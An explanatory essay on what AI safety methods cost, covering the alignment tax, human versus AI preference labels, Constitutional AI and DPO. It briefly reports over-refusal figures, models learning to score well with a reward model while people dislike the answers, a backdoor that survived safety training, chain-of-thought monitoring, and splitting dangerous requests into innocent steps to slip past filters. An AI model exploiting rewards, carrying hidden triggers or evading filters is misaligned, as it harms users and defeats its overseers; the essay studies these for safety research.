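# How Research Lowers the Cost of AI Safety Methods

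## What does it cost to make an AI system safer?

An AI safety method is anything a developer does to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. A company may train its chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon, run a second program that screens conversations for misuse, or spend weeks testing a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. These methods take computing power and staff, can delay a release, and sometimes make the product a little worse at its job. Researchers call this extra cost the alignment tax. They worry about its size because developers compete with one another and can usually leave out a safety method they find too expensive. Risk management in the industry remains largely voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

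Safety costs arise at different stages of building and running a model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, begins with pretraining, in which computers process an enormous amount of text and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples or ratings, for instance to make it follow instructions or decline dangerous ones. Fine-tuning needs less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour. Inference is the computation that produces each answer once the model is in use. A developer pays for training once per model but for inference with every question, so a safeguard that adds a little computation to each answer can cost more than one that adds a month of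 training.

### Five kinds of cost

Some methods add training compute, the processing that goes into a model before release. In adversarial training, for example, the developer alters inputs to fool the model, trains the model to resist them, and usually repeats the process. Other methods add human labour, as when people compare thousands of answers so that a model can learn from their preferences. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made a rough guess at the combined cost for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 fine-tuned on human feedback. He put it at 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3 itself. Most of that effort did not depend on the model's size, so the same work would be a smaller share of the cost of a larger, more expensive model.

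Inference compute is the recurring cost, because developers pay for it every time they run the model. They usually measure it as overhead, the extra computation a safety method adds as a percentage of what the system would use without it. If a developer generates two answers to every question and keeps the better one, the overhead is 100%. Generating four answers to a tenth of the questions adds 30% (Leike's post gives 40% because it counts the first answer too). Leike proposed measuring lost performance in the same unit, as the extra inference compute the safer model would need to regain its old performance.

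Lost capability is harder to define. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's score on a set of general tests after safety training. This is easy to compute, but standard tests miss one of the most common losses, the refusal of harmless requests. The refusal rate measures that loss as the share of ordinary user requests that a safeguard blocks. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) also counts any other loss of usefulness on harmless requests, compared with how well the same model answered before safety training. The comparison helps show whether a model that answers badly in Swahili, for example, got worse during safety training or was never good at Swahili.

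Losses like these can drive customers away. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and found more users. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not be the reason.

Making an AI system safer can also delay it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), argued that a careful project to build a very advanced AI would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a project that cut every corner. He drew on analogies with other engineering, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software written at 100 times the usual cost per line. His estimate is a reasonable prior for a novel project with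 little room for error, but it isn't based on measurements of AI projects. Leike described an actual case at OpenAI, which took about nine months to collect the data, train and evaluate its first aligned version of GPT-3. It could later produce a fairly good model in three months, largely by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect that saving to last, because models that do work too hard for people to judge will need different training methods.

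Developers can sometimes trade one of these costs for another. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined how easily an observer can spot misbehaviour in the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The reasoning of a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than that of a larger model that reasoned briefly, but the smaller model used more inference compute and was slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax". The comparison did not include the longer wait for an answer.

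### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is whatever extra money, time or compute an aligned or safer AI system requires, and whatever capability it loses, compared with an otherwise similar system. "Aligned" means, roughly, that the system tries to do what people want of it.

If the tax is zero, the safer system is as good and as cheap as the alternative, and nobody has a reason to deploy anything else. At the other extreme, making the system safe removes everything that made it useful, so alignment is impossible in practice and the only choice is between an unsafe system and none. Most real methods fall in between, though the tax can also be negative. Leike reports that people comparing answers preferred, on average, a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, because a raw language model is not trained to be helpful.

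Wiktionary traces the term "alignment tax" to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In technical papers from 2021 and 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI used the term more narrowly, to mean the points a model loses on standard tests after training on human feedback. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper gave a commercial reason to avoid the tax, which is that it encourages people to use models that are more capable but unaligned. More recently, researchers have used "safety tax" to mean the damage that safety training does to a model's step-by-step reasoning, as *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts.

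Christiano saw two ways to respond. One is to pay the tax, which requires either companies willing to bear the cost or agreements and laws that make them all bear it. A comment under his post on the talk, *AI alignment landscape*, describes part of AI policy as work on society's ability to pay. The other response is for researchers to reduce the tax, either by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding cheaper ways to align the kinds that companies already build. Reducing the tax also makes it easier to pay, because getting companies to accept a smaller cost takes less willpower or coordination.

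### How much safety each level of spending buys

A single figure for the tax omits how much safer the system became. Suppose one safeguard has a 2% tax and stops a third of attacks, while another has a 10% tax and stops nearly all of them. Comparing only the taxes would hide the difference in protection. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off in an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a reasoning model on two different safety datasets. The dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. The experiment compared only two datasets, but that is enough to show that the tax on that model varied with the safety data used.

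*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) plots a technology's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety tax on the vertical axis. The safety tax is spending on safety as a percentage of spending on capability. For each level of risk that people will tolerate, a curve shows how much tax they must pay as the technology grows more powerful. The less risk they tolerate, the higher the curve. A reader who knows what tax the world is willing to pay can see which curves cross that height, and so how much risk remains.

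The shape of the curves depends on the problem. Some problems have a lasting solution that costs little to reuse, as error-correcting codes did for noisy signals, while others, like computer security, need new work with each advance. Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to mix the two, with costs peaking while researchers work out how to be safe and then falling to a lower, permanent level. The height of the peak probably matters most. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to coordinate around, but one that reaches 1,000 times the spending on capability would require extraordinary cooperation. These curves are illustrations, and nobody has plotted the real ones for AI.

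Drawing the tax as a curve shows two ways to spend less on safety. A developer can move along the curve, accepting more risk, or research can lower the curve, so that the same safety costs less. Only the second is progress. To tell them apart, every measure of cost needs to be paired with a measure of protection, meaning the harm a method prevents on a stated test.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) fixes a safety target and then measures the data or compute needed to reach it. Canale found no earlier paper that had measured this directly across model sizes. In a reanalysis of public data on small text-classifying models, the compute needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as the 0.6th power of model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Other risks behaved differently. In a separate experiment, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden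 trigger that sets off bad behaviour, in models of five sizes. Between 128 and 256 training examples removed it when the trainer knew the trigger, but it survived safety training in four of the five models when the trainer did not. The models were open ones of up to 72 billion parameters, and Canale makes no claim about the leading commercial systems. The backdoor result suggests that the data or compute needed to protect a model can depend heavily on what the developer knows, and research can supply that knowledge.

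Developers can also save money by using expensive safeguards only on the actions that most need them. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a safeguard that multiplies the cost of an action by 100 adds only about 10% to the total bill if the developer applies it to one action in a thousand. The difficulty is identifying which actions need the safeguard.

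### The same overhead in two businesses

Whether a company can afford a given tax depends on its profit margin. Imagine two companies that each charge a dollar for the same amount of model output and have no expenses except computing. The first spends 80 cents on computing and keeps 20. The second has more efficient technology, so it spends 20 cents and keeps 80. Both then add a safeguard that raises their computing costs by 25%. The first company spends another 20 cents, which eliminates its profit. The second spends another 5 cents and still keeps 75.

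The first company could raise its price to 1.20 dollars, but it might lose customers. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. Lowering the overhead helps most the developers who were most tempted to skip the safety method. If research cut it from 25% to 5%, the thin-margin company would get back 16 of its lost 20 cents, while its rival would gain 4 cents and might hardly notice.

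### From a lower cost to a legal requirement

The hope that research can bring costly safety methods into general use rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Research lowers the cost of a safety method.
2. The cheaper version still protects.
3. Developers then adopt it.
4. Governments can then require it.

A safety method may stay expensive despite years of research, or become cheap for reasons that have little to do with safety research, such as better chips.

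A cheaper version may also protect less than it seems to. Developers check protection partly by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. But a safeguard that does well against the attacks its designers thought of can still do badly against later ones. A common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a method and the data it handles in use. For example, a filter trained on blunt requests for dangerous information may miss the same request split into innocent-looking steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this technique among those that still get harmful answers out of AI systems.

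Even a safety method that needs almost no computing power can go unused if engineers would have to rebuild their training process around it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) states that developers are more likely to use safety techniques with a low "tax", which includes both lost capability and difficulty of implementation. This is plausible, but it is the judgement of researchers who want their own technique adopted, and they offer no data on what companies do.

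A low cost weakens one objection to a government rule, but lawmakers still need the votes to pass it and a way to check that companies comply. They can also require a method while it is still expensive, which amounts to Christiano's option of making everyone pay the tax.

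## How did AI feedback cut the cost of human labels?

Human-feedback training (RLHF) uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a model towards answers that people prefer. It depends on labels that record which of two answers a person thought better. Researchers first cut the cost of these labels by training a model to predict people's judgements, so that people needed to judge only a small sample of a system's behaviour. They later cut it further by having a model make many of the judgements in that sample.

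### Learning preferences from a small sample

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more of it. This works well when a formula can calculate the reward, such as the score in a video game. It is harder when only a person can tell whether the result is good, because the program may need thousands of hours of practice and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, addressed this problem in three steps.

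Contractors first compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. Each choice took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people answered more consistently than when they scored each clip. Comparisons also suit language models, since people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

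The second step was to fit a reward model, which gives each clip or answer a score. The scores have to predict people's choices through this formula, where d is A's score minus B's:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

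In the third step, the program practised by reinforcement learning, using rewards from the reward model. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that this reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the program never got past the first level of Q*bert, though it matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some other games. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, though a backflip would be hard to describe in a formula.

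Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, or less than a cent per label, and the computing for one Atari game cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on labels would soon bring little benefit. Labels for language models cost far more, because the labeller may have to read several hundred words and check whether they are true.

Developers also have to keep buying labels as the model changes. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, and it played the same rally endlessly. The reward model had been trained only on early behaviour, so it judged later behaviour poorly. Developers of language models have a similar problem. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advises them to collect preferences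 on answers from their own current models, which means that old labels gradually become less useful.

### What InstructGPT left to pay for

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the three steps to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to give the model a starting point. They then ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, some from users and some they had written themselves. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave six to 36 comparisons per prompt and so more data for each answer they read. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts and no new labels. It included a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because otherwise the model can learn to produce answers that score well with the reward model but that people dislike.

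The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion operations per second.) Ouyang and colleagues do not say how much the labels cost. But if Leike's rough guess of 5–20% for the whole effort is right, most of the money probably went on other things, mainly labels, staff time and trial runs. The team usually had only one contractor label each comparison, "for cost reasons", even though two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

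### Written principles in place of harmlessness labels

Human-feedback training typically used tens of thousands of preference labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tried to do without the human labels that mark which of two answers is less harmful. They replaced these labels with about ten principles written in ordinary English, which they called a constitution.

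The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. One prompt was a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. They then told the model to criticise its answer for anything harmful or illegal and rewrite it accordingly. In the new answer, the model warned that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeated the criticism and rewriting several times, using principles drawn at random, and fine-tuned a model on the final answers.

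In the AI feedback stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge, which is a language model doing the labeller's job, then picked the answer that better fitted a given principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these AI labels and human labels for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method. The older models had learned to dodge difficult questions because the crowdworkers who labelled their training data rewarded evasive answers. In the new test, Bai and colleagues told evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Human labellers given the new instructions might also have produced a better model, but the developer would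 have had to pay for the labels again. With AI feedback, a developer can change a principle and generate new labels.

The method did not remove people from the process. They still wrote the provocative prompts, labelled answers for helpfulness and judged the finished models.

### The same training with human and AI labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had PaLM 2 Large, one of Google's language models, label pairs of answers that people had already labelled. They then trained two copies of a much smaller model, one using the human labels and the other using the AI labels, and asked people to evaluate both.

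On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained on AI labels over the starting model 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels over it 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the two trained models was statistically significant. Both wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which explains part of their lead, but the two were still about equal after adjusting for length.

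Evaluators judged 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. The test conversations came from the same collection as the training data, so a new kind of attack could give a different result. It is slightly puzzling that the reward model fitted to AI labels was worse at predicting which answer people had called safer (69.7% correct, against 72.1% for the one fitted to human labels). Lee and colleagues infer that a reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices is an imperfect guide to how useful it will be in training.

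An AI label cost an estimated $0.06 at OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4, compared with an estimated $0.67 for a human label. The AI estimate covers reading a post and two summaries and writing a short explanation, then repeating the process with the summaries in the opposite order. The human estimate is based on Google Cloud's list price for a person to read about 300 words. These estimates leave out the cost of training labellers, hiring experts and setting up the AI system.

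By 2026 the gap was wider. Lambert puts a piece of human preference data at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a piece of AI feedback at less than $0.01. A developer who needs 100,000 comparisons would pay roughly:

| Prices used | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 estimate | $67,000 | $6,000 |
| 2026 estimate | $100,000 to over $1 million | Under $1,000 |

AI labels were about 11 times cheaper than human labels in the first estimate and are at least 100 times cheaper in the second. The two human prices are for different work, so they do not show that human labels became more expensive. The fall in the AI price is easier to interpret, because language models have become much cheaper to run for a given level of ability.

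A million dollars is a small sum for a company that trains leading models, but most university groups cannot afford it. Lambert credits cheap AI feedback with opening this kind of research to people who could not previously afford it. AI feedback also saves time, since a typical contract for human preference data delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers may have to book labellers for mathematics or programming weeks in advance.

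### What AI labels get wrong

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise is random error, such as a tired labeller clicking the wrong button, and it tends to cancel out over thousands of labels. Bias is error in a consistent direction. If a judge favours long answers, buying ten times as many labels from it only reinforces the reward model's preference for long answers.

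The order of the answers can have a large effect on which one an AI model prefers. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, following position rather than content. The smallest PaLM 2 model did this in 56% of cases. Averaging the results from both orders reduces the problem but takes twice as much computation. Repeating the question in the same order does not help. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites a test of two commercially deployed judges that gave almost the same verdicts each time but were still severely biased by position.

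Judges also tend to favour answers from models similar to themselves. This is especially worrying when the judge is closely related to the model in training, because they may share mistakes. If both have learned a false claim about a medicine, the judge may reward the answer that repeats it, and nothing in the training will correct the error. The method can still work when the judge and the starting model are identical. In one such experiment by Lee and colleagues, people preferred the trained model's answers 66% of the time. A model can evidently pick out better answers than it usually writes, but human evaluators won't mark down a shared mistake they don't notice.

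AI labels are inaccurate on some tasks. In *HRLAIF*, a Tencent study, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as the judge and compared its labels with people's. The labels matched 78% of the time on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, where chance agreement is about 50%. The judge tended to reward detail and style over correctness. After training on these labels, the model won more comparisons with other models' answers, but the share of its answers that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points.

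Li and colleagues then gave the judge the correct answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice questions and had it check responses against them first. Its accuracy rose to about 80% on both, while the cost per prompt rose only from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan. With this fix and some extra training against harmful prompts, the model's satisfaction rate ended 2.08 points above its starting level. These changes are small, equivalent to losing 11 satisfactory answers and gaining five on a test of 240 prompts. GPT-3.5 is also a very weak judge by current standards, and today's models would make far fewer mistakes in mathematics. The fix requires a correct answer to check against, which developers rarely have when judging whether an answer is harmful.

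In safety training, a wrong label can reward a dangerous answer if the judge misreads a dangerous request as harmless, or an unnecessary refusal if it misreads a chemistry student's question as a threat. The developer sees only the verdict and cannot tell which misreading caused it. Lyu and Rahmani tried to make the process easier to inspect by having a language model record specific facts, such as whether a request asks for step-by-step instructions, and then applying eight written rules to choose the better answer.

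Training on 465 pairs labelled this way reduced a model's refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 45% to 41%, but also reduced its refusals of toxic requests from 86% to 85%. Anyone can check how the rules produced a label, but the recorded facts may still be wrong. In a separate check on 200 prompts, the language model failed to produce a usable record for eight, all harmful requests about self-harm.

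### Using a few human labels to correct many AI ones

Mixing human labels with AI labels does not remove the AI labels' bias. Lee and colleagues trained a model on both kinds at once and found no improvement over human labels alone. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead use the human labels to measure the AI judge's bias and subtract it.

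Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. The developer has people label a small sample as well, and finds that the judge picks the longer answer in 70% of those pairs but people do so in only 55%. The judge's bias towards length is then about 15 percentage points, and the developer can correct for it across the whole set without knowing which individual labels are wrong. Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

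corrected loss = loss on all the AI labels − (loss on the sample with AI labels − loss on the sample with human labels)

Some pairs in the sample also get more weight than others, in case the sample's answers came from a different model. The human labels only have to measure the disagreement between people and the judge, so a developer with a better judge needs fewer human labels.

Xia and colleagues tested the correction with direct preference optimization, a training method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. They deliberately biased their judges towards position, length or the judge's own style, which cut the judges' agreement with the trusted labels to 63–67%. With trusted labels for a fifth of the data, the corrected models came close to models trained entirely on trusted labels. The trusted labels came from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in two tasks and a program that rates sentiment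 in the third, rather than from people. The experiments therefore show that the method can correct one model's labels towards another's. Human labels are noisier and may be harder to work with.

The correction reduces the saving. If a fifth of the 100,000 comparisons need a human label, the developer pays for 20,000 human labels, which cost between $20,000 and $200,000 or more at Lambert's prices. The AI labels add less than $1,000, so the total is still about a fifth of the cost of using people throughout. Other researchers save money by sending only the difficult comparisons to people, but this works only if they can tell in advance which ones the AI judge will get wrong.

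### Where developers still buy human labels

Lambert recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human labels later. Companies rarely publish their mix of human and AI feedback, and many regard their human data as a competitive advantage. NVIDIA has combined AI feedback with human preference data from the labelling company Scale AI. A smaller contract for human preference data costs around $500,000. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never contributed to a finished model.

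Much of the human work has moved to tasks that are harder to automate, such as writing training prompts and solving problems at the limit of a model's ability. Lee and colleagues report favourable results for AI feedback but argue that trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased model could seriously harm someone.

Companies can also collect human preferences from their own users almost for free. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and the image generator Midjourney learns from which pictures people select. These choices are useful for learning what customers like but much less useful for making a model harmless, because a user who asks for something dangerous will probably choose the answer that provides it.

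## What did direct preference methods save, and what did they lose?

AI feedback made labels cheap, but developers still had to use reinforcement learning to train a better model from them. Most early systems, including InstructGPT, used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In 2023 a group mostly at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a much simpler calculation with the same goal. In one later comparison, DPO needed a fourteenth of PPO's machine time. But DPO also has a flaw that can make a model less safe, even when the developer trains the model only to refuse dangerous requests.

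### Why PPO is expensive

In PPO, the model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model towards answers that scored better than expected. PPO limits the size of each adjustment to keep training stable.

This takes at least four models, according to *Efficient RLHF* (2023). One is the reward model. Another is the actor, the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, which the algorithm uses to measure how far the actor has drifted. The critic predicts the score an answer will get, and the algorithm compares the actual score with that prediction to see whether the answer did better than expected. Each model can have billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The actor and critic need extra memory because they are learning. The experiments in *Efficient RLHF* updated only a small set of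 added parameters, because updating the whole model had an "extreme cost".

PPO also requires the model to write new answers throughout training. It writes them one word or piece of a word at a time, which makes poor use of chips designed to do many calculations at once. *OPPO* (2025) found that generating answers used less than 40% of the capacity of the three types of chip it tested.

The method is also sensitive to its settings, including the learning rate, the penalty for drifting and even the random numbers that start the run. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) report in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* that a bad choice can make the model collapse. A developer may therefore pay for several failed runs before getting a good one.

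### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the goal that PPO already had, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the starting model:

maximise: average reward − β × average drift

Log-ratios measure drift. An answer's log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. A log-ratio of 0 means training has not changed how likely the answer is, and +1 means the answer is now about 2.7 times as likely. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes drift.

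Mathematicians already knew the exact solution to this problem:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one. Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one of which scores a point higher. The ideal model is then e² (about 7.4) times as likely to give the higher-scoring answer as the other.

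Nobody can use this formula directly, because calculating Z would mean scoring every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

reward = β × log-ratio + β × log Z

Any language model's probabilities imply the set of rewards for which that model would be optimal. The model can therefore act as its own reward model if Z can be eliminated.

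The preference formula used to fit reward models does this, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same Z, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. What remains is the margin:

d = β × (log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer)

DPO puts this margin into the preference formula and adjusts the language model itself until people's recorded choices are as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is:

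loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−d)))

Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected one has −1. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The formula assigns a 57% probability to the choice people made, and the loss is about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69, so the model has made some progress on this pair. Each update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, and pushes harder on pairs the model ranks wrongly.

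The developer no longer needs a critic, a separate reward model or new answers during training. The developer still needs the reference model, but can run it over the data once and save the results.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither model had trained on. These results were encouraging for a much simpler method, though the models were small and PPO is easy to run badly.

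### How much computing it saved

*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 models, reports that PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one. PPO's average scores were slightly lower, but the team had not tuned PPO carefully and thought it could do better with more work.

Other offline methods, which train on stored answers as DPO does, have also needed much less computing than PPO. Hu and colleagues, at NVIDIA, used 730 GPU hours to train an eight-billion-parameter model with PPO and 65 with their own offline method. (A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI training chip.) Their method uses a reward model to score 100,000 stored answers, writes each score into the prompt and trains the language model on the result. When the trained model is used, the prompt specifies a high score.

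People found the two models about equally helpful on 160 test prompts, but they did not judge whether the answers were true. Hu and colleagues had not fully optimised their PPO system, so better engineering would narrow the gap. It would probably also shrink the largest saving in this literature. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) reports 95–120 hours for PPO and 54 minutes for its own method, which is also not DPO.

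Fine-tuning is a small part of the bill for a company that pretrains its own models, as the figures for InstructGPT showed, so these savings matter more to a university group or small company that downloads a free model and pays only for fine-tuning. The lower cost also allows more experiments. The Tulu 3 team did most of its preference experiments with DPO because each round of PPO and reward modelling cost more.

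Later variants removed more components or changed how the loss treats long answers. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) describes ORPO, which merges the initial fine-tuning on example answers with the preference stage and needs no reference model. SimPO also drops the reference model. It scores each answer by dividing its log-probability by its length, and requires the preferred answer to score higher by a minimum margin.

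Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, compared DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that adjusts for length, using data on safety and helpfulness. With the best settings, all three scored about the same, though SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's. With good but not optimal settings, DPO's results fell sharply, more than those of the other two. The comparison took roughly 86,000 GPU hours. DPO made each run cheaper, but a developer may still need many runs to find settings that work well.

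### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. In the worked example, these were +2 and −1. If they were −5 and −10 instead, the margin would rise to 0.5 and the loss would fall to 0.47. By this measure the model would have improved, even though the preferred answer would be about 150 times less likely than before training. Since probabilities add up to one, some other answers would have become more likely, possibly ones that nobody has labelled.

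Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless when the probability moves to answers that mean the same thing, but they found that it can move to answers with the opposite meaning, even in very simple cases. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% and "Yes" became much more likely.

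This happens because a model represents words as lists of numbers, in which words with related meanings tend to share features. DPO's update follows the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share. What remains may have little to do with saying no, and the update can even make "Yes" more likely.

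Safety training can easily create pairs like this. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. They had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt, then used another model to label refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the label only recorded which refusal a reward model scored higher.

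After DPO training, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the unsafe training prompts, down from 74.4%. The refusal rate of Google's Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models also refused far fewer of the unsafe prompts held back for testing. The training had no competing aim, such as helpfulness, that could explain the fall.

The researchers found a way to prevent this with fairly little compute. They measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were, which takes one pass through the data, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar representations. Training on those pairs made the models refuse more unsafe requests than before. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the problem returned above that. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer also kept refusals from falling, but raised them less.

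The filter cancels some of DPO's savings. A developer who keeps one pair in 20 must generate and label 20 times as many pairs to get the same amount of training data. This may be affordable with AI labels but would be very expensive with human ones.

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) found a different problem when they used DPO for safety training on several families of open models. DPO made the models much harder to provoke into harmful answers, but they also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers in general. SafeDPO, a variant that uses labels for whether each answer is safe, had the same drawbacks. Both methods made the preferred answers less likely during training. At a β of 0.01, DPO's answers became so poor that the safety score was meaningless.

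Likelihood displacement accompanied too few refusals in one set of experiments and too many in the other, though the models and training pairs differed. A developer watching only the loss could not have told which problem was developing.

Cherednichenko and Klypa propose a loss, also called Suan, that compares the two answers in a pair and also penalises drift in each one separately. It protected almost as well as DPO, without the extra refusals or the fall in quality. But they tuned Suan's settings and ran the older methods with the defaults from the original papers. Because DPO's results depend heavily on its settings, the comparison probably favours Suan.

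### Stored answers and fresh ones

Another weakness of offline training is that the model gets no feedback on mistakes it starts making during training. Online training avoids this by generating and scoring new answers as the model changes.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta separated the effect of fresh answers from the choice of algorithm. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy that wrote the training answers: never (offline), every few steps (semi-online) or at every step (online). A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the answers to ordinary chat requests.

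| Training | Mathematics (% correct) | Chat (% of comparisons won) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO achieved about half the improvement of online DPO on both tests. Since both used the same loss, the gap came mainly from the stored answers. Semi-online training closed nearly all of the gap, and it can be faster than fully online training because many chips can generate answers at once without waiting for the latest update. The experiments used only one starting model, and on chat requests, updating every 100 steps was too unstable.

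These results help reconcile DPO's early success with later findings. Alfano and colleagues, reviewing comparisons up to 2024, conclude that PPO is better overall when a developer can afford it, partly because it trains the model on the model's own current answers. DPO can still outperform a PPO run with poor settings or an inaccurate reward model.

Online training brings back much of the computation that DPO removed. The methods compared in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) generate 8 to 16 new answers per prompt and have a judge model make 16 to 20 evaluations of them. Each round uses 20,000 prompts, so it requires at least 160,000 new answers.

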